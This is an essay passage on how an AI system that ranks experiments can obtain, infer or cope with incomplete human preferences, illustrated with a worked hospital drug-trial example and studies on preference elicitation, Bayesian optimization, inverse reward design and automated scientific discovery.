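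Whether a trial satisfies the principle can depend on the hospital's utilities. Suppose test E has already shown that the new drug works, and the hospital is considering a randomized trial to look for the side effect. With $w$ at 60, adopting the drug is worth 100 points without the side effect and 40 with it. The drug is the better treatment either way, so the trial seems to violate the principle. With $w$ at 300, adopting the drug is worth 100 points without the side effect and −200 with it. It is then uncertain which treatment is better, so the trial is permissible. Without a value for $w$, a ranker cannot determine whether the principle rules out the trial.

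A ban on a subject such as "toxin research" would exclude work on antidotes and might miss a dangerous experiment described in other words. King observes that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy, and he argues that controls should depend on the risk, not just on the field or its terminology.

Instead of interpreting these rules itself, the ranker could forecast how the hospital's ethics committee would rule. This is a factual question, so the forecasts can be checked against past rulings. If the forecast is nearly certain for 950 of 1,000 candidate experiments, the committee needs to review only the other 50. This works less well for new kinds of experiment, which the committee has never considered and its members may disagree about. The hospital must also decide how certain a forecast has to be to replace the committee's review, since wrongly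 excluding an experiment loses a useful test and wrongly approving one could hurt someone.

### What exactly does an instruction ask for?

Even a precise constraint can fail if the description of the experiment is vague. King quotes a published protocol that tells researchers to incubate yeast "with shaking overnight". "Shaking" could mean 20 or 400 revolutions per minute, and "overnight" could mean 12, 16 or 24 hours. These choices can change the state of the yeast and therefore the result. The value, cost and risk of an experiment depend on such details. With $w$ at 300, for instance, one error in ten was enough to make test E worthless.

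Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, measured how much can depend on details an instruction leaves out. They created 30 simulated research problems about an AI model with six components, some of which might explain an improvement in its performance. An experiment removes one or more components and repeats the measurement two to twelve times, so there are 693 possible designs. Each design has a cost, and each problem has a budget of 4, 6 or 8 units.

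The researchers asked two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, to propose experiments. In some requests the models only had to name an action, and a fixed program filled in the rest. In others they had to specify which components to remove and how many repeats to run. A design's score was its information gain per unit of cost, as a percentage of the best possible within the budget. Designs over budget scored zero.

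| What the model had to supply | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The name of an action | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| The component to investigate | 25.4% | 25.1% |
| A complete design | 75.6% | 57.2% |
| A complete design and a prediction | 74.8% | 53.5% |

Arxidin and colleagues report that asking for complete designs raised the score by 466 per cent for DeepSeek and 328 per cent for Qwen. Much of that increase reflects how the executor handled incomplete answers. Given only a name, it averaged the scores of the same four generic designs for every problem, which is why both models scored 13.4 per cent. Picking at random from all the designs within budget would have scored 44.3 per cent. The models' complete designs beat that by about 31 points for DeepSeek and 13 for Qwen. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a bad default can ruin a reasonable instruction than that language models design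 experiments well.

The missing details also affected whether an experiment stayed within budget. One of the executor's four designs cost 4.1 units, which was too much for the 11 problems with a budget of 4. When the models specified complete designs, 715 of 720 were within budget.

People who review a ranking may also have a different experiment in mind from the one the program evaluated. In a separate part of the study, 18 people who said they had graduate research experience compared written proposals. Their rankings mostly agreed with the information-per-cost score. But they preferred a proposal with a few details to a bare name, while the bare name sometimes scored higher because the executor had already filled in the design. This is weak evidence about careful review, since 12 of the 18 finished in under ten minutes, or less than ten seconds per comparison.

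A hospital can avoid much of this by ranking complete designs instead of ranking experiments by name alone. The ranker may fill in missing details, as long as it shows them and checks the finished design against the constraints. If the laboratory later changes a detail, the earlier value and safety check may no longer apply.

### Which RNA probe is easiest to make?

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) describes a case in which laboratory experts supply a cost that the calculation left out. The scientists wanted to find out which parts of an RNA molecule other molecules could reach. They could test a part by making a probe that was designed to attach to it and would glow if it did. Making and testing probes was expensive, so an algorithm calculated the value of information for each probe.

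A group of probes scored much higher than the rest. Some of these were easier to make because the laboratory already had the materials, but the calculation did not include this. Reyes and Powell gave the scientists a chart of every probe's value, instead of only the best one, so the scientists could weigh ease of manufacture against the value of the information. Choosing the easier of two probes with nearly equal value loses little information and may save days of work.

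Reyes and Powell describe a similar problem with settings such as temperature. The calculated value is often highest at the extremes, where experiments are hard to run and the model is least reliable. A scientist who knows this can choose a more moderate setting.

Reyes and Powell remark that scientists naturally drift towards the easiest experiments, so scientists left to judge the cost themselves may give ease too much weight. Listing the extra days of work in the specification would limit this, because the ranker could then show how much information is lost by choosing the easier experiment.

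Review by scientists probably works best for problems that affect them directly. Someone who has to make a probe will quickly notice that the materials are missing, but is less likely to notice emissions, a delay to another laboratory's work, or a way for a stranger to misuse the result. Reyes and Powell warn that a robotic laboratory can no longer rely on a scientist's expertise to make up for gaps in the mathematics, so a robot would start making the top-ranked probe even if the materials were missing.

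## Must the AI infer preferences that people cannot state?

The scientists choosing an RNA probe could correct the ranking because they recognized that it left out a cost. A hospital that has to supply $w$ may not already have a value in mind. Psychologists have found that people often have no such number until somebody asks for it, and that how the question is asked affects the answer.

In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme views of how people answer questions about their values. One is that people already have a considered answer to any clear question about what they want. The other is that they have only a few basic values and must work out from these what they think about anything unfamiliar. A hospital weighing a new side effect against a cure probably has to work out its preference from basic values.

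### Do two ways of asking give the same answer?

The best-known evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 88 per cent of the time they set a higher selling price on the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent set a higher price on the long shot.

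People setting a price on a bet seem to start from the amount they could win and then adjust it too little for the odds. When they choose between bets, they give the odds more weight. Preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant meals, which give people no dollar figure to start from.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A hospital deciding about a drug doesn't have those conditions, because it decides once and never sees what would have happened otherwise.

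Another experiment that Slovic reviews is closer to the hospital's problem. People compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life. Of those who chose between them, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent preferred the programme that saved more lives. Slovic favours the explanation that the most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they fill in a missing figure.

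This is a problem for the question about a 46 per cent chance of the side effect, where a refusal puts test S first. The ranker could just as well ask what chance of the side effect would make a drug that certainly works exactly as good as the old one. An answer of 60 per cent implies a $w$ of about 167, which puts test E first. If the hospital's staff give both answers, the ranking depends on which question the ranker asks.

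The researchers picked pairs of options that were likely to produce reversals, so ordinary questions probably produce fewer. But the questions that matter for ranking experiments also involve close trade-offs, because those are the ones that change the order.

Slovic and two colleagues have argued that an interviewer in this position should help people build a value they can defend, as an architect would, rather than expect to dig one up, as an archaeologist would. The hospital could put both questions to a committee, show its members that their answers conflict, and have them settle on a $w$ and give reasons. The philosopher Douglas MacLean warned that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences and has to avoid dominating the patient. A ranker that words the questions would have similar influence over the hospital.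 The hospital can limit that influence by fixing the wording before anyone sees a ranking and by asking for $w$ in at least two ways.

### How many of their objectives do people forget?

A specification also has to mention everything that matters. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list their own objectives for a decision they know well. Business students tried to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a course or a summer internship. They then saw a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these matched one they had already written.

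| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives | Listed without help | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business course | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business course, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. More time did not solve the problem, even for students making a real decision about an internship, who had a week to think and a reminder halfway through.

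Many of the missing objectives were important. The executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. For 35 per cent of them, the top-ranked objective was one they had failed to list. In the internship study, students rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

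These figures may exaggerate how incomplete a specification would be, because some items on the master lists overlap. The internship list, for example, has separate entries for improving one's résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers. Students could match one of their own objectives to several entries, and Bond and colleagues think they did so too generously. Even so, a student who overlooked a match would seem to have missed an objective. The three studies also didn't test whether a missing objective would have changed anyone's decision. Sometimes it clearly would. If the hospital forgot about the side effect, the ranker would set $w$ to zero and test S would be worth nothing.

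Helping people remember their objectives takes fairly little effort. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought enough. In later experiments, people listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when the researchers named categories to think about, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better.

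An AI could do all of this, and it could also draft the master list from the complaints that followed similar decisions at other hospitals. The hospital would still decide which items matter to it, so the AI would be reminding it of its preferences rather than inferring them. Tired committee members might tick everything on a long list, but the internship study offers slight evidence against this. Students in that study gave only 2.9 out of 9 to an objective that none of them had mentioned and that the researchers had slipped into the final ratings.

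### Can the ranker leave a number blank?

Once the side effect is on the list, the ranker can leave $w$ unspecified and report only that the order of the tests changes when $w$ is about 217. If a hospital's answers for $w$ range from 100 to 180 depending on how someone asks, the ranking stays the same because all of those values are below 217.

This gets harder when more than one number is missing. Adopting a drug that doesn't work has so far cost the hospital 50 points. If that loss is $k$ instead, then for values around those in the example, the order changes at

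$$w = 100 + \tfrac{7}{3}k$$

The switch comes at $w = 170$ if $k$ is 30, at 217 if $k$ is 50, and at about 263 if $k$ is 70. One question about the side effect is therefore no longer enough to choose a test. A hospital that is certain $w$ is 200 but can't say whether $k$ is 30 or 50 doesn't know which test to run.

With twenty missing numbers and a thousand experiments, the ranker could not give a readable description of every point at which the order changes. But if the hospital can run only one experiment, the ranker can keep just those that come first under at least one combination of values the hospital considers possible. How much this shortens the list depends on how widely the values range. If several experiments remain, someone still has to choose among them, as SWOG's committee did.

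### How much is an answer worth?

If the hospital has to choose a test before it has settled on $w$, the ranker can average over the possible values. Suppose $w$ is equally likely to be 60 or 300. Test E is worth 34 points if $w$ is 60 and 5 if it is 300, for an average of 19.5. Test S averages 14, so E is the better choice. If the hospital worked out $w$ first, it would run test E if $w$ was 60 and test S if $w$ was 300, for an average of 25.75. Learning $w$ first is therefore worth 6.25 points.

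This is the same value-of-information calculation, but the unknown is the hospital's own preference and the experiment is a question. It shows which questions are worth a committee's time. Asking about a drug that certainly works but has a 5 per cent chance of the side effect would be useless, because the hospital would adopt it whether $w$ was 60 or 300. Asking about a 46 per cent chance would show which value is right, so that question is worth the full 6.25 points, minus the value of the committee's time.

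If $w$ could equally well be anything from 60 to 300, learning its exact value would be worth only about 2.2 points. Most of the possible values would leave test E ranked first, and the rest are closer to the point where the ranking switches. Asking the one question about a 46 per cent chance would again gain all of that value.

Unreliable answers are worth less. In the earlier case where $w$ is either 60 or 300, the question is worth 4.45 points if the committee gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the committee is wrong more than about 35 per cent of the time, the hospital should ignore its answer and run test E. Preference reversals make error rates of this size conceivable. If two ways of asking disagree in 45 per cent of cases, and there is a right answer, at least one of them must be wrong in at least 22.5 per cent of cases.

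The averages also depend on which value the hospital treats as fixed. In the calculation above, it knows that an effective drug is worth 100 points and is unsure only about the side effect. It might instead be sure that the side effect subtracts 60 points and unsure whether an effective drug is worth 100 or 20, with the loss from an ineffective drug shrinking in proportion. The same two rankings would be possible, and test E would still be the better choice without knowing which was right, but finding out would be worth only 1.25 points. Somebody has to decide which value to treat as fixed, and no measurement can settle that.

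### Asking questions between experiments

A hospital planning a long series of experiments can leave some questions about its preferences to answer between experiments. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, propose alternating between experiments and short interviews. Their method is for experiments that each produce several outcomes, such as a car design test that measures the car's weight and how well it protects people in different crashes. They point out that people often cannot write a formula that combines such outcomes into one score.

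The method uses two statistical models. One predicts the outcomes of experiments that nobody has run, and the other estimates how much the person likes each combination of outcomes. In an interview, the person sees two combinations at a time and picks the one they prefer. The program uses these answers to update the second model, then uses both models to choose the next batch of experiments, averaging over the uncertainty in each.

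To choose each question, the program looks for the pair of outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{g(y_1),\,g(y_2)\}\big]$$

where $g$ is the person's unknown utility. This is the expected utility of whichever option the person prefers. Calculating the value of information for every possible question would take much longer, but Lin and colleagues prove that if the person answers without error and the achievable outcomes are known, the pair that maximizes this simpler quantity is also the most valuable question.

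A question with two answers can lead to at most two recommendations, so asking the person directly which of those two outcomes is better is at least as useful as the original question. The program therefore only has to compare pairs of outcomes it might recommend. If the answers contain errors, the value of the chosen question is lower than that of the best error-free question by at most 0.43 times the noise in the answers, with noise measured in the same units as utility.

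They tested the method on simulated problems, including the design of a car's cab and its crash safety. In the main comparison, the program held three interviews of 25 questions each, with a batch of experiments after each interview. It consistently found better designs than the other methods that had to learn the person's preferences, and was second only to a program that knew the utility function from the start. Asking all 75 questions in one session, after the first batch of experiments, worked about as well, which would suit a committee that meets rarely.

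The program did best when it asked only about outcomes that its model predicted were achievable. When it could ask about any combination of outcomes within wide limits, it wasted questions on trade-offs that no design offered. Similarly, a hospital would waste time debating how to value a cure rate that no available drug could reach.

Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, go further and ask people only about outcomes that experiments have already produced, because people may be disappointed to learn that an option they liked doesn't exist. They also assume that people never like a package less when one of its outcomes improves. On six test problems, each repeated 20 times, their method did better than the earlier one, and this assumption accounted for a good part of the gain. The assumption fails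 for outcomes such as a drug's concentration in the blood, where both too much and too little are bad, unless somebody redefines the outcome as the distance from the target.

Long lists of attributes may still be a problem. Some related methods learn directly from comparisons between experiments, without modeling outcomes. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, report that such methods work poorly when an experiment has many adjustable settings, and propose searching near the best design found so far. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for how much one more comparison would improve the final choice. The formula often does better than existing rules on standard test problems, though they describe a case where it does badly.

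Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used formulas instead of people to answer the questions in their studies. In the main tests by Lin and colleagues, the formula picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however much better the other option was. Wang and colleagues thought this unrealistic, and made errors more likely when two options were nearly equal.

Both studies therefore assume that a fixed utility exists and that errors are random. Repeating a question easily reduces random errors. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. But the errors in the road-safety experiment depended on the form of the question, so asking the same question three times would only have repeated them. All the interviews in these methods use direct choices, so a program could become confident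 about a $w$ that answers to a matching question would contradict. The simulations are good evidence that a program can find a stable preference with a few dozen questions, but they do not show what happens when the person has no stable preference.

### Learning from what people have already done

Instead of asking, a ranker could estimate preferences from what the hospital has already written or decided, such as its old specifications. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot should treat the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In one of their examples, a robot's designer gave scores to grass and dirt but never thought about lava. If the robot later meets lava, it shouldn't conclude that the designer is indifferent to it.

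For a hospital that stated the figure $s$ for the side effect when its true value was $w$, the assumption is roughly

$$P(s \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V_w(\text{test chosen under } s)\big)$$

Here $V_w$ is the value of a test to a hospital whose true figure is $w$, and $\beta$ measures how carefully people write specifications. A stated figure is likely if it would have led to a good choice at the time.

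Suppose the hospital wrote 60 when tests E and S were both free. Any figure below about 217 would have given the same ranking, so nobody had a reason to debate whether it should be 45 instead. If test E now costs 30 and test S costs 5, the order changes at 50. A ranker that applies the old figure literally will put test S first. One that uses inverse reward design will treat the figure as too imprecise for this choice. The robot in the lava example responds to its uncertainty by avoiding the lava. Avoiding the unfamiliar would be a poor rule for choosing experiments, which are often valuable because they are unfamiliar, so a ranker should ask the hospital for a better figure.

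Scientists' habits are another possible source. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Emulating Expert Insight*, wanted a program to choose measurements the way an expert would when there is no single quantity to maximize. An expert mapping how a material changes with temperature will measure most densely where the results change fastest. Their formula gives measurement $i$ the value

$$U_i = \sum_{j} g(y_i,y_j)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{h(x_i,x_j)^2}{2\,h_{\min}(x_i)^2}\right)$$

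where $g$ is the difference between two results, $h$ is the distance between the conditions that produced them, and $h_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest other measurement. Suppose measurements at 10, 20 and 30 degrees give results of 0, 0 and 1. Their values are about 0.14, 0.61 and 0.74, so the program will look next around 20 to 30 degrees, where the change occurred.

In two simulated tests, the program's error was roughly a tenth of that from evenly spaced measurements. On real data from barium titanate, a crystal that changes structure as it warms, it did no better than even spacing until the researchers added a neural network trained to recognize the structures. The program then concentrated its measurements on the transitions, but evenly spaced measurements still showed the overall composition at least as well.

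Carbone and colleagues wrote the formula to match their idea of how experts think, rather than deriving it from a record of experts' choices, and they don't report comparing its results with what experts would choose. It is closer to a stated utility than an inferred one, and somebody still has to choose $g$. With the wrong $g$, a sudden change in a tablet's colour could be worth as much as a sudden change in its toxicity.

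Language models can draw on much messier evidence, such as minutes of meetings, guidelines and letters of complaint, and can also conduct the interviews. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model ask people about their preferences, for example which articles they would like to read, and then used the answers to predict their decisions in new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves. People also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of, which might help with the omissions that Bond and colleagues found.

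A hospital could check a model that predicts its preferences by hiding twenty past decisions from it and counting how many it gets right. If the model has learned mostly from other hospitals, the test might reveal that it is predicting what a typical hospital would want. But a high score would only show that the model can predict what the hospital does, including its mistakes.

### Was it a preference or a mistake?

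Suppose the hospital once refused a drug that was certain to work and had a 30 per cent chance of the side effect. If it judged the risk correctly, $w$ must be above 333, and it should run test S first. But perhaps the doctors had just seen a bad case and treated the 30 per cent chance as if it were 60 per cent. In that case, a hospital with a $w$ of 200 would also have refused the drug, and it should run test E first.

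In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, because it depends on both what the person wants and how they decide. Whatever a person does, they could be perfectly rational and want exactly that. They could also want the opposite and always pick the worst option, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observations won't help distinguish between them.

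Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't rule out the absurd accounts by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. Those accounts are about as simple as any other, and probably simpler than the truth, which has to include a long list of human biases. The AI therefore needs some assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and it can't get those assumptions from the behaviour.

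Modest assumptions may be enough, since people infer each other's preferences every day and often get them right. Suppose the ranker assumes that the hospital would rather cure patients than not, and that it misjudges probabilities in much the same way whatever the decision is about. The ranker can then estimate that misjudgment from a decision about money. If the hospital pays $600,000 to insure against a 30 per cent chance of losing $1 million, it may well be treating 30 per cent as 60, and it probably did the same with the drug. This also assumes that the hospital isn't simply very averse to large losses, which its finance department could confirm or reject without knowing anything about drugs.

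Assumptions like these work well for errors that people would admit to. Doctors who learn that they doubled a probability will probably want the ranker to correct for it. Other cases are harder because people disagree about what the error is. The casino players priced the long shot too highly to fit their own choices, but Slovic cautioned that this did not make the choices their true preferences and the prices a mistake. SWOG's dispute over drug prices raises the same problem. A ranker might accurately predict the members' next vote from how little weight costs had carried in the trials they approved, but that would not establish whether the low weight was an error to correct.

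## What if the decision that matters is not on the list?

Even a ranker given the hospital's exact goals can put the tests in the wrong order if the hospital ends up doing something that was not on the list of actions. So far, the hospital could only adopt the new drug or keep the old one. Suppose $w$ is 300 and a nurse suggests a third option: adopt the drug and monitor every patient's blood. Monitoring subtracts 20 points from the score and always prevents the side effect.

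Adopting with monitoring is worth 80 if the drug works and −70 if it does not, or 5 on average, so without a test the hospital would now choose it. With test E, the hospital would adopt with monitoring if the drug works, which is worth 80, and keep the old drug if it does not. The average is 40, so test E is worth 40 − 5 = 35. Test S shows only whether the hospital can skip the monitoring, and is worth 14. Before the nurse spoke, test E was worth 5 and test S 17.5, so the ranking has reversed.

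Nobody's preferences changed, and neither did any fact about the drug. With monitoring on the list, test E ranks first whatever $w$ is, so a committee that had spent weeks settling $w$ would have wasted its time. If a hospital had time for only one test and ran test S before the nurse spoke, it would average 19 points instead of 40.

The best argument that a ranker must construct goals is that much research proves useful through actions nobody had thought of when the experiment began. If people cannot list those actions, they cannot fully specify the goals. The ranker still has to rank the experiments, so it needs its own standard for which knowledge is worth having.

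It is hard to say how often this happens. The famous cases are a biased sample, since few people remember the experiments that led to no new action. A late-stage drug trial mostly informs the decision its designers had in mind. Basic research may have no such decision, and the argument is much stronger there.

### Why can't the formula price an unknown option?

To find the best action after each result, the net-value formula needs the utility of every action in every state of the world. An action that nobody has described has no such utilities. The ranker could add a blank entry to the list, meaning "something we will think of later", but the ranking would then depend on what the ranker assumed about that entry.

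Suppose the missing action is a booster instead of monitoring. The booster is a second medicine that makes the new drug work in everyone but lowers the value of the outcome by 20 points. The side effect is as likely as before. Adopting the drug with the booster is worth 80 points without the side effect and −220 with it, so the hospital most needs to know about the side effect.

| Actions open to the hospital, with $w$ = 300 | Value of test E | Value of test S |
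|---|---|---|
| Adopt or keep | 5 | 17.5 |
| Adopt, keep, or adopt with monitoring | 35 | 14 |
| Adopt, keep, or adopt with the booster | 5 | 56 |

When there are two problems, an action that fixes one makes it more valuable to learn about the other. A forecast that some new action will turn up therefore helps the ranker only if it includes roughly what the action will do.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie this kind of calculation, was aware of the difficulty. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes him as summing up his own approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing one with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that looking before leaping is always feasible in a *small world*, but that a large world has some bridges nobody can cross beforehand. Binmore's *On the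 Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. The hospital with two actions and two tests is in a small world, but a funder of basic biology is not.

Economists have since tried to extend the theory to people whose list of possibilities grows. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define a state of the world as a full account of what every available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are four states. Adding a third action makes eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new action would lead to. For example, the hospital's old state "effective, with the side effect" splits according to whether monitoring would prevent the harm.

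Under their axioms, a decision maker keeps many of its beliefs and preferences after a discovery. If it thought one old possibility was twice as likely as another, it still does after a discovery that adds new possibilities alongside them. Its ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes also stays the same, however many actions are added to the list. The hospital, for example, valued cures and side effects just as it had before the nurse spoke.

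Karni and Vierø distinguish new actions from new consequences. One of their examples of a new action is the nuclear chain reaction, which gave people a new way to produce two familiar things, electricity and explosions. Their examples of new consequences include syphilis, which Europeans did not know was a risk of sex before they reached the Americas.

The distinction weakens the argument that a ranker must construct goals. If a new action leads only to familiar consequences, the hospital has already said how much it values them, and the ranker only needs to forecast how likely each one is. It needs a new preference only when the action has a new consequence. Monitoring patients through their phones, for example, would raise a privacy question that the specification doesn't address, while monitoring them by blood test has only familiar consequences. Important inventions often introduce both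 new actions and new consequences, as nuclear power did with radioactive waste.

In a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø let people anticipate discoveries. They add a consequence called "none of the above" and give it a probability and a utility. The utility is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone who fears it. Their example is a choice between the familiar sea route from Spain to India and an untried one to the west. Suppose reaching India is worth 100 and sinking is worth 0. The familiar route reaches India 80 per cent of the time. The western route reaches India 50 per cent of the time, sinks the ship 30 per cent of the time, and leads to something unknown the other 20 per cent. Sailing west is then the better choice only if the unknown is worth more than 150.

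A hospital could in principle give a ranker such a number, but that one number has to cover every discovery, including both syphilis and penicillin's effect on infections, which is another of their examples of a new consequence. They also left anticipating new actions, which the hospital was missing, to future work.

### Is it better to think or to test?

A hospital might instead work on completing the list before it ranks anything. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) works out how the gain from adding missing states of the world compares with the gain from an experiment, but it does not do the same for missing actions.

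Suppose two strains of an infection are equally likely to arrive, and the hospital has heard of only one. It stocks medicine for that strain, which cures 100 patients if that strain arrives and none if the other does, for an average of 50. A hospital that knew of both could stock a mixture that cures 90 patients either way. Knowing of the second strain is therefore worth 40 more cures, and a test that shows which strain is coming is worth another 10. If the best mixture cured only 60 patients, knowing of the second strain would be worth 10 and the test 40. The two values always add up to 50, so the more the hospital gains by thinking of the missing strain, the less a test can add.

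Missing actions do not follow this rule, because adding an action can either raise or lower the value of testing. Adding monitoring to the list makes the hospital 5 points better off without any test and raises the value of running both tests from 35 to 42. Adding a third drug that was certain to work and had no side effects would reduce that value to zero. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether its tests are worth more or less than the ranking shows until it knows which actions it has left out.

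The guarantee that free information never hurts can also fail when someone is unaware of some possibilities. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can have negative value even for someone with accurate beliefs about everything they are aware of, because they may misread what they learn.

### Adding actions as the work goes on

The simplest remedy is for people to revise the list after each result. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that they will have to. He describes science as the allocation of limited time, attention and money, and says that selection continues throughout a project. Even a goal as clear as curing cancer leaves people to choose among more trials than anyone could run. He thinks these choices depend on values and that a machine cannot be held accountable for them. His group has built a website where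 scientists rate and comment on research ideas from both people and AI, so he has some stake in the conclusion.

Accountability is a good reason for people to approve a list of actions, but it doesn't mean people have to think of the actions themselves. An AI that has read about thousands of drugs could well have suggested monitoring before the nurse did.

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of this kind. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add desirable features and constraints. Several AI agents then generate hypotheses, criticize them, and rank them in a tournament. By default, the system looks for ideas that are plausible, new, testable and safe. Scientists can add ideas or redirect the system at any point.

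In one study, Co-Scientist looked for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed thirty of its top suggestions for a form of leukaemia and chose five drugs to test, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of these, binimetinib, had done poorly on its own in patients whose leukaemia had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, a new action using a familiar drug.

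The system then had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. The specialists tested three, and one, KIRA6, had an effect. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at about an eighteenth of the dose needed for control cells without leukaemia. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the control cells, so the drug may help only against some forms of the disease.

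Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank four AI systems' answers to 11 research goals that the experts had written. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is the top. Ranking at random would have given 2.5, so this was only slightly better than chance, and Gottweis and colleagues say they need larger studies. The laboratory results are better evidence that an AI can suggest actions worth considering.

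Throughout, the scientists gave the AI a purpose, and it came up with ways to achieve it. The hospital could use a ranker in the same way. The ranker would propose monitoring and forecast its effects, and the hospital would decide whether monitoring was acceptable and how much any new consequences mattered.

The AI could still change the ranking through the actions it suggests, without altering any probability or utility. Test E ranks first if the AI proposes monitoring, and test S ranks first if it proposes the booster. The hospital can guard against this by comparing the rankings with and without each proposed action, and by asking a second system for proposals.

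### Averaging over possible uses

When people cannot wait to see which actions become available, they can estimate how likely each one is. Suppose the hospital thinks it is equally likely to have monitoring, the booster or neither by the time it decides. Test E is then worth 15 points on average and test S about 29. If monitoring has an 80 per cent chance and the other two cases 10 per cent each, test E is worth 29 and test S about 19. An AI could make these forecasts of what inventors will do, although it would have few similar cases to learn from.

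Averaging gets harder when the users differ as well. A result about how cells repair themselves might help cancer doctors, cosmetics makers and weapons designers. Forecasters can estimate how likely each group is to use it, but someone has to decide how much each group's gain counts, and whether the weapons designers' gain counts as a loss. Loredo defends information gain on the ground that strangers will use an astronomer's estimate for many purposes. This avoids the question of how to weigh their gains, because it scores only accuracy.

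### Can surprise replace a decision?

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that needs no research question. People give it a dataset, and it proposes hypotheses, writes programs to test them, and uses the results to choose what to investigate next. It searches for findings that differ from its predictions.

To measure surprise, the system asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. If the model says yes $k_0$ times out of $n$ beforehand and $k_1$ times out of $n$ afterwards, its average beliefs are

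$$m_0 = \frac{1+k_0}{2+n}, \qquad m_1 = \frac{1+k_0+k_1}{2+2n}$$

A finding counts as a surprise if $m_0$ and $m_1$ fall on opposite sides of one half. Suppose the model outputs "yes" eight times out of ten before the result, so that $m_0$ is 0.75. If it outputs "yes" only once afterwards, $m_1$ is 0.45 and the system scores a point, but if it outputs "yes" three times, $m_1$ is 0.55 and the system scores nothing. The search returns more often to lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying neglected ones.

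The system found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. The researchers also replaced the reward with the model's direct ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. People with advanced degrees in science and related fields then judged the findings.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
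|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change of belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Rewarding changes of belief was by far the best way to surprise people, but judges rated the resulting findings no more useful than the others. Even rewarding usefulness directly did not help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The judges may also have found usefulness hard to rate because nobody had told them what decision each finding was for.

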